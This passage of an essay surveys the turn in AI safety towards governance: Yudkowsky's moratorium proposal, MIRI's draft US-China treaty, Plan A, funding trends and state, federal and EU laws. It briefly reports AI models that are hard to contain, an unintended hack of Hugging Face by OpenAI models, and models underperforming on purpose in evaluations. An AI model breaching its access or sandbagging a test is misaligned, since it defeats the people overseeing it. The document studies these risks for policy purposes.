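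Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March he wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. Getting from the first idea of AI to GPT-4 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought solving safety could easily take half as long. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to shut down the big clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and cap computing power, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

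In 2001 he had rated relinquishment negatively. As recently as June 2022 he had written that humanity could not just "decide not to build AGI", because chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. The one exception he allowed was a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth. His article described much of what such a halt would require.

The new element in his proposal was force. Under his 2007 classification, stopping a technology needed the cooperation of nearly everyone and was therefore hopeless. In a note added to the article two days after it appeared, he agreed that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would still be impossible. But a coalition of nuclear powers could act without the other countries if it was willing to strike their data centres, as Israel had struck an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. He also relied on dangerous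 projects being large enough to find and bomb, which the lone hacker of 2001 was not.

Some readers accused him of proposing nuclear strikes. He answered that he had meant conventional attacks on data centres, carried out even if the other country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thought people who ask for a law or a treaty should admit that it ultimately rests on force, but he rejected the charge that he was calling for "violence", because he was asking for lawful force.

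He had lost confidence in the engineers, and by his own reasoning from 2001, that made even an unlikely ban worth attempting. He was still not optimistic about governments. He wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal, and that he had spent twenty years looking for options that were "Not This".

On 30 May, company leaders including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a much shorter statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It was a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories.

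The laboratories' leaders signed the sentence two months after a public call for them to stop, which is evidence against the fear that talk of danger would end the friendship with the laboratories. But the sentence did not commit them to anything, and what followed counts against Grace's guess about the ten most important leaders. At least three of them had now said publicly that AI might cause human extinction, yet their companies carried on training larger models. Each company still had reason to fear the others, even though their leaders agreed about the danger.

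### MIRI changes its plan

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that the institute had changed its strategy in 2023 and now had three aims. The first was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless people. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first. The third was research, which was likely to get a lower priority than the other two.

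Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Its own research push had failed, and it thought the rest of the field had mostly avoided the hardest problems. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also made MIRI more pessimistic, because they were more impressive than some of the staff had expected and made it more plausible that somebody could build a deadly AI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

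The other reason was that the public had shown more interest in AI risk in 2023 than MIRI had expected at the start of the year. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Harlan Stewart noted in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that it had led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023 Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability of catastrophe.

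Grace had predicted this in 2022, when she wrote that ordinary people were easier to convince than the professors and Twitter users her friends argued with. Yudkowsky wrote in his article that friends had told him something similar. When people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build the thing, and this had given him "a tiny flash of hope". MIRI could have tested the public's reaction years earlier, although before ChatGPT people could not have tried the technology for themselves.

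Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, he wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. He thought the groundwork might be useful after a serious but survivable accident, even if legislators ignored MIRI now.

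Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the overall choice in a footnote to the announcement. Thiergart accepted a short-term push on communications and policy, but thought MIRI's longer-run strength was research and wanted it to hire more people for experiments. In Thiergart's view, government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories needed technical arguments backed by evidence more than the public needed philosophical ones. Thiergart expected more from influencing the laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years, and wanted researchers to work out how regulators could measure whether a system was safe.

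MIRI partly took this advice. By April 2024 it was setting up a technical governance research team, which started with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and was meant to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. Its job was to find the limits of the companies' own safety policies, design better standards and advise policy-makers. The next month, in its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) ranked this work, along with policy and communications, above technical alignment research.

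Some readers of the announcement thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early. One estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard to solve. Physicists had similarly spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. This is a fair reason to keep funding unusual ideas, but it is risky to rely on an unpredictable breakthrough arriving before a deadline.

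Another reader worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research seemed to make progress in the next few years, even if the progress was illusory. A defender of the new strategy replied that MIRI should state its real reasons, and that the difficulty of alignment was one of them. Without the premise that researchers would fail to solve alignment in time, the defender wrote, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention."

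## Governance to buy time and governance as the solution

That defender wanted governments to step in because the engineers were behind schedule, while others want governments to stay involved for good. Both may ask for the same law, such as a ban on large training runs, but they disagree about when it should end.

Buying time means using governance to delay dangerous AI until another solution is ready. That solution is usually alignment research, and the restrictions can be lifted once it succeeds. Governance as the solution relies on permanent institutions, as aviation does. Better engineering has made flying far safer, but nobody expects it to make safety inspectors unnecessary.

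Suppose that in 2045 a company presents a method for controlling a superintelligence, and nearly every expert agrees that it works. Someone who only wanted to buy time would then lift the ban on building one, while someone who saw governance as the solution would still ask who will control the machine and whether the public wants it at all.

### Proposals and how they end

In November 2022, the month before Grace's essay, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued on LessWrong that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers should work on buying time. They put the current share at about 20%. Delaying AI by a year gives every alignment researcher an extra year, including the best, whom they thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. A typical researcher might therefore do more good by delaying AI than by studying alignment.

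They wanted tests that could persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, experiments showing that real systems fail in the ways theorists had predicted, and meetings to build trust between laboratories. They were mostly not thinking of laws, and they said they had little experience of governance work.

By July 2026 Thomas Larsen was promoting a much more political version with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI 2040*, the group's recommended scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this plan, called Plan A, companies keep training stronger models in data centres that both countries can inspect, with a ceiling on ability that rises at the same rate for both. Development then pauses when AIs reach the level of the most brilliant humans, and those AIs work on alignment.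 Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

MIRI's off switch is harder to classify, because it is only the legal and technical ability to stop AI development. In its research agenda, MIRI wants the switch to lead to a worldwide halt until the field has good reason to think progress can resume safely. MIRI argues that even people who see no need for a halt today should want humanity to be able to call one. The agenda compares the off switch and halt with three other courses and rates the danger of each.

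| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races for global dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are MIRI's judgements, and someone more hopeful about alignment would fill in the first column differently. MIRI also lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, its preferred course, because something has to follow it.

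Other proposals add conditions that engineers cannot meet by themselves, even by proving that a system is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

The American bill that Sanders and Casar describe in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines two restrictions. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has working rules and a way of reviewing models, so ending the pause depends on an institution rather than a theory being ready. It would also ban superintelligence without setting any condition for lifting the ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, calls this ban permanent. A later Congress could still repeal the law. Violators could face up to 20 years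 in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill would also ban more than superintelligence in the usual sense, because its definition includes AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The ban would therefore cover the brilliant AI systems that Plan A relies on to do research, so someone who wants to buy time in Larsen's way has a strong reason to oppose it.

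### What buying time assumes

The argument for buying time needs three premises:

1. People can find the missing solution.
2. A delay advances the solution more than it advances the danger.
3. The delay lasts long enough.

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him. Nobody has shown that it is. If it isn't, a delay still gives everyone alive some extra years, but it would have to become a permanent ban to do more. People who campaign for a temporary halt seldom explain what they would do if alignment research kept failing.

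An example with illustrative figures shows how the other two premises work together. Suppose that, at the present pace, making superintelligence safe takes 30 more years and building a dangerous one takes 9. Thirty years is about what Yudkowsky suggested in TIME, and nine was the median in MIRI's 2023 poll. A halt that stops all dangerous work but lets safety research continue as before would then have to last 21 years.

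In a real halt, safety research may slow and dangerous progress may continue. Let *s* be the speed of safety research during the halt and *d* the speed of dangerous progress, each as a fraction of its normal speed. Each year of the halt closes the gap by *s* − *d* years, so the halt must last 21/(*s* − *d*) years. But if dangerous progress continues at all, it produces a dangerous AI after 9/*d* years, even if the halt is still in place.

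| Safety research | Dangerous progress | Halt needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal speed | Stopped | 21 years |
| Normal speed | Quarter speed | 28 years |
| Normal speed | Half speed | None is long enough: the danger arrives in year 18 |
| Half speed | Stopped | 42 years |
| Half speed | Quarter speed | None is long enough: the danger arrives in year 36 |
| Double speed | Quarter speed | 12 years |

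With these figures, dangerous progress has to stay below three-tenths of the speed of safety research, so a halt that only slightly favours safety is not enough.

A halt could slow safety research too, because much of that research consists of experiments on the newest models. Supporters of Plan A raise this objection to MIRI's proposal. Larsen and his co-authors argued in 2022 that delay is most valuable just before somebody builds a dangerous AI. Researchers would know more by then, and a year of alignment work with AI assistants might be worth five to ten years without them.

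Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous, so people who wait for the last safe moment may miss it. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. The first AIs able to help with alignment might be too weak to solve it quickly, while stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust. An early halt therefore gives researchers years that are less useful to them, while a late one is more likely to come after the accident. Anthropic and OpenAI staff report that their strongest internal models are hard to contain, which is a reason to stop early.

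A longer halt has more chances to fail. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives several reasons for haste in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. During a halt, the world also remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, risks that a safe AI might reduce.

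If an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year (another invented figure), it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years, a 53% chance of lasting 21 and a 43% chance of lasting 28. Plan A's ten-year agreement would be easier to keep than MIRI's decades-long one, but ten years are enough only if AI assistants make safety research much faster. In the example above, research would have to go more than twice as fast as normal.

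### Waiting for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people as they are now can solve alignment, and hope a halt would give humanity time to produce smarter people. Yudkowsky defended this in January 2026 in an online debate with three old acquaintances from the Extropians list: Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. An unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), reports that he had "some hope" for enhancing human intelligence. He argued that many humans start out friendly and that others can tell whether making them smarter has worked, whereas nobody can tell from a young AI's pleasant answers whether it will be friendly later. He also liked the idea of a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would alter one of themselves, watch what happened and proceed from there.

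This is close to what Eugene Leitl had asked for in 2001, when he wanted to hold AI back until people could be uploaded. Yudkowsky answered that waiting was too much to ask.

Kokotajlo is less impressed by enhancement. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, he called it one of several ways the world might become better prepared, along with better public understanding and widely available lie detectors. He worried that a few genetically enhanced prodigies might simply build superintelligence faster. He also worried that brain implants might make people smarter and slightly mad, and that a million users might not wait for a safer version. He thought raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

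A reader answered that people in a world that much less intelligent than ours would never have noticed the danger of AI, so people in a more intelligent one would probably see options that nobody can see now. Most enhanced people would presumably want to stop the few who raced. This is a good argument for wanting cleverer people, but anyone who selects embryos for intelligence today must wait some 25 years for the first of them to start research. The plan also gives a small group of very able people a great deal of influence over everyone else's future. Brilliance has not stopped today's scientists from building AI, so Yudkowsky's enhanced humans would also need to be more cautious than they are.

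### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published the full text of MIRI's proposal in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the proposal's fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first and then bring in all other countries.

Under the agreement, countries would ban the largest training runs and monitor smaller ones. A company that wanted to train a model in the monitored range would tell an inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body what code, data and computation it expected to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The inspectorate could then examine the model at intervals and pause the run if it found something alarming. It could also authorise specialised training, for example for medical purposes.

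A limit on training is hard to enforce if companies can hide their chips, so governments would gather every sizeable cluster into a small number of monitored buildings. Police and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and informers. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs.

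The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier, such as ways of training a model across many small sites. It would expressly permit work on medical diagnosis and industrial automation. Each country would need an agency to enforce these rules. The precedents MIRI cites include the American law of 1946 under which nuclear information is "born secret", and a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

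To detect violations, any member could request an inspection at short notice, whistleblowers would get protection, and the United States and China would continue to spy on each other. A country accused of breaking the rules would have five days to answer. If it was trying to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or force against the facility. They would have to limit the damage, explain their reasons publicly and stop when the project stopped. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to help the others remove its capacity to build superintelligence.

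*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposed an International Superintelligence Agency whose fifteen-member council would settle most questions by majority vote. The November version instead starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which must agree unanimously. That is more realistic, since neither country would let a majority of smaller ones decide its security. But the council could not find either country guilty without that country's consent, and nobody could force a superpower that withdrew to dismantle its data centres. The agreement would mainly give the two countries early warning, and each would still have to deter the other by threatening to resume the race or take more drastic action.

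Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it through joint promises, regular contact between officials, and shared tests of inspection methods. The US and Chinese governments have taken some small steps of this kind. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would begin such a dialogue by November. In late November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side had explained how this would work. MIRI's path begins with talks and promises like these, which nobody can check, and the two governments are still far from allowing Chinese inspectors into an American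 data centre.

The drafters also concede that the agreement has technical weaknesses. Companies can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, so a limit on training does not cover every improvement. A new kind of AI that needed few chips would undermine the agreement. The draft also lets existing chips survive, so a country that broke away could resume AI development quickly. Destroying the chips might mean a decade or more of rebuilding, but the drafters wanted to preserve the use of current AI. They think the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, and that delay makes it weaker.

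### Outsiders, algorithms and the way out

A country that refuses to sign could carry on and overtake everyone who stopped. MIRI replies mainly that if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make the most advanced chips, and the chips it already had would wear out. Members would offer access to shared computers and help with the cost of monitoring. They would also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or assist the banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

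MIRI compares this with the treatment of Iran and North Korea. The comparison supports the claim that outsiders would suffer, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. *A Draft of a Treaty* points out that India, Pakistan and Israel did too, and it calls for a stronger commitment because even one superintelligence would be too many. MIRI's better argument is that advanced chips are harder to make than nuclear weapons. No poor, isolated country has come close to making them. The halt can therefore survive if a country like North Korea stays out, but probably not if a country like China does.

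Controlling chips limits what AI can do only to the extent that ability depends on chips, and better algorithms weaken that dependence. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips. If the computation required falls threefold each year, then in about eight years the same training will fit on 16 H100s, MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster. To make the limit last 21 years, governments would have to slow that progress to about 1.5-fold a year. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea". It also explains why a shorter delay is attractive.

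One reader of *AI 2040* wanted to go further by requiring security clearances for AI researchers and imprisoning anyone who spread a discovery. The reader noted that Google had freely published the transformer and that its rivals then built on it. Another reader replied that if American and Chinese scientists watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and each could run it in secret. Kokotajlo thought restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Secrecy can slow the spread of a method, but once both governments know it, the agreement would eventually depend on both of them being afraid to use it.

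Critics also complain that MIRI has no plan for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions: an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring. They do not explain how to meet these conditions. A defender can fairly answer that people in 2050 will know more than anyone drafting a treaty in 2025, and that a detailed schedule would be guesswork. But somebody has to fund the research in the meantime, and the summary of the agreement does not require anyone to do so. An amendment also needs both superpowers' approval, so either could keep the halt going after the other was satisfied. The halt might then end through withdrawal and a new race instead of a joint decision.

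### Max More on control and ageing

According to the Stellar Moments summary of the January debate, More, the philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, argued that only a "global authoritarian regime" could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the EA Forum, similarly argues that a global pause is unlikely to work and that the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

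Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise computers. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites and control exports, that narrow rules and shared control would limit abuse, and that the present course could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. The last point is a strong answer to anyone who thinks alignment will succeed, but it is less useful to MIRI itself, which expects that nobody will control a superintelligence built with present methods.

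How intrusive a halt must be depends on how long it lasts. The largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors could leave ordinary people alone. Scher and colleagues agree that if better algorithms made home computers dangerous, monitoring them would not be morally desirable. More's warning is therefore a weak objection to a ten-year agreement covering a few hundred large buildings, but a much stronger one to an agreement that has to last for generations.

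Mark Miller, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, fears a different concentration of power, in which one superintelligence dominates the world. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, he argued in an earlier debate with Yudkowsky that a pause would make this more likely. MIRI's exit conditions give his argument some support, because if a halt ends with one internationally monitored project, nobody else is likely to have a comparable AI to keep it in check.

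More also considered the people who would die during a delay. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by an open supporter of More, reports him arguing that everybody is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help. If AI can cure ageing, delaying it means that more people die. Counting only people alive now, each year of delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to make up for these deaths, so a 21-year halt would have to lower it by roughly 20 points. That is plausible if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky estimates, but impossible if the total risk is only 10%.

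### Politics in the service of engineers

Using governance to buy time retains much of technical solutionism, because researchers are still expected to make the decisive discovery and the role of politicians is to give them time. On this reading, the halt is the old plan with a later deadline, and Yudkowsky's hope for enhanced humans still relies on engineering, but in biology instead of computing.

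A defender could answer by comparing the situation to an epidemic. Doctors may believe that only a vaccine can end it and still think quarantine essential, because without quarantine most patients will die before the vaccine arrives. Technical solutionism treats politics as secondary or unnecessary, but people who ask two superpowers to inspect each other's data centres for decades do not. Scher and colleagues also want to use the time to address problems that alignment would not solve, including unemployment and the concentration of power. Kokotajlo wants to use the delay to spread AI's benefits as well as to make it safe.

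I would not expect the answer to be the same for every proposal, because much depends on what happens when the waiting ends. 

Under Plan A, once people are confident that AIs are aligned, they give the AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders still decide everyday policy. An aligned AI would refuse to launch missiles for a president attempting a coup. This arrangement resembles Yudkowsky's Sysop on a smaller scale, and it substitutes engineering for some of the most important political safeguards. MIRI's draft leaves the decision to restart with governments, which could demand more than a technical proof. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill is not solutionist at all, because no engineering discovery would end it.

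## How far the field has turned, and whether it turned late

Some campaigners and politicians have gone as far as backing a bill for a permanent ban. Staffing and budgets are a better guide to the field as a whole, and they show governance work growing alongside technical research without replacing it.

### Money and staff

By one rough estimate, about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 did non-technical safety work. By 2025 the numbers were about 600 and 500, so the non-technical share had risen from 25% to 45%. Non-technical work includes more than governance, though, and one reader of the estimate thought governance had been growing more slowly than technical research.

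Grants show a similar rise up to 2023. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data project on LessWrong, added up individual grants and found that governance received $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. The project reports this as a 46-fold increase in governance funding, but that figure depends heavily on the starting year. The $55 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 was larger than the project's total for governance from 2020 through 2023.

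Since then technical work has attracted large sums. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient has also hired a lead for its policy work in Washington, but it gave no separate figure for policy.

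Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The total counts some money twice, and the bulletin does not divide it between technical and governance work. Several smaller funders lean towards governance. Macroscopic names governance as its only AI programme, and Astralis pays for international cooperation in Asia and governance work in Europe. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants programme, wants liability laws, speed limits and off-switches. But even if these three funders spent every dollar on governance, the total would be about $264 million, roughly a quarter of what Coefficient expects to commit to its technical, security and fieldbuilding portfolio.

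There is much less evidence about opinion. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, that included a question about the field's mistakes. Longterm Wiki's summary of the answers lists neglect of policy alongside insularity and too much abstract reasoning. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and they answered with hindsight, after ChatGPT's release.

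### Paying for elections

Money from the community reached American elections before AI was an issue in them. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had written about superintelligence policy with Bostrom and Dafoe, ran for Congress in Oregon, mainly on preventing pandemics. A political group funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, but he lost the primary.

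By 2026 two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, were fighting over AI regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

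Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of regulation.

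The November results are just as hard to interpret. Leading the Future lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most, but most Republicans backed by either network also lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI. The spending is also an imperfect measure of the safety community's turn to governance, since Anthropic builds the systems in question. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

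### California and New York

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. In California a sponsor is an outside group that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it, so a safety group was now helping write binding law about catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

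The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of where people used the models. A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it was finalized. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature's version had allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version follows California's law more closely. Hochul signed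 it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
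| Largest fine | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Safety groups got laws passed by giving up the parts that would have forced a company to change a dangerous model. The remaining requirements may still be useful, because a published plan gives employees, journalists and courts something to hold a company to. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which counts Illinois as the third state with such a law, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

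States are only now setting up the laws and offices to regulate AI safety. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that the Illinois law starts in 2027. Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the state's oversight office made that hire only in September, when the governor also said that New York could require an AI "kill switch". A dedicated enforcement team followed in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

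The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit in November accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, companies may have to worry about what they do before a release as well as what they publish about it.

### Europe and Washington

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models, which have many uses. The Future of Life Institute urged legislators to add such rules well before ChatGPT was released. They eventually did, although France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation instead in late 2023. The rules took effect in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the accompanying code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google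 signed it, but Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

In Washington, safety groups have spent much of their effort defending state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Safety groups opposed it alongside child-safety campaigners and state officials from both parties, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

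Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and in return states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about advanced AI. The trade looks attractive only if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state ones and somebody enforces them.

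Another bipartisan bill would give the government a version of the off switch that MIRI wants. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm. The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that by September lawmakers from a wider range of positions were willing to regulate, though not necessarily soon. Federal efforts had not stopped New York from preparing to enforce its law in November. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

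The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went much further than any of these laws by calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In 2023 the institute had asked only for a six-month pause. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed that year's sentence about extinction, did not sign the new statement. Supporting a prohibition, unlike expressing concern about the danger, would have meant stopping work.

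### People who kept technical work first

Demand for technical training has risen along with the budgets. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. Some in the community complain that its training has become too focused on producing researchers. Many of those researchers probably support regulation too, so preferring technical work is not by itself evidence of solutionism.

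In October 2023, for example, Paul Christiano wrote that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce the risk. But he thought it would be politically difficult and costly, and he did not want it to be the only option. He supported policies under which companies commit to stop if a model becomes more dangerous than their safeguards can handle, partly because these policies could lead to regulation. He later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, which brought his technical knowledge into the government.

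Other safety advocates think a pause would do harm. Besides warning about tyranny, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of newer models to test their ideas on and push development towards countries with looser rules. This resembles the 2001 case against bans.

### Governance done by engineers

Much of the growth in governance work is technical. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance invited work on "technical AI governance" as well as law and international coordination. The research organisation FAR.AI announced a technical governance division in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Governments have also become major funders of technical safety. Britain's AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million of the roughly $764 million in grants that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* itemises.

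Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are the largest example. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon needs people who can design the test, get the model's best performance and notice if it is underperforming on purpose, which a lawyer cannot do alone. But the test does not determine how much danger the public should accept, or what happens to a company that exceeds the limit.

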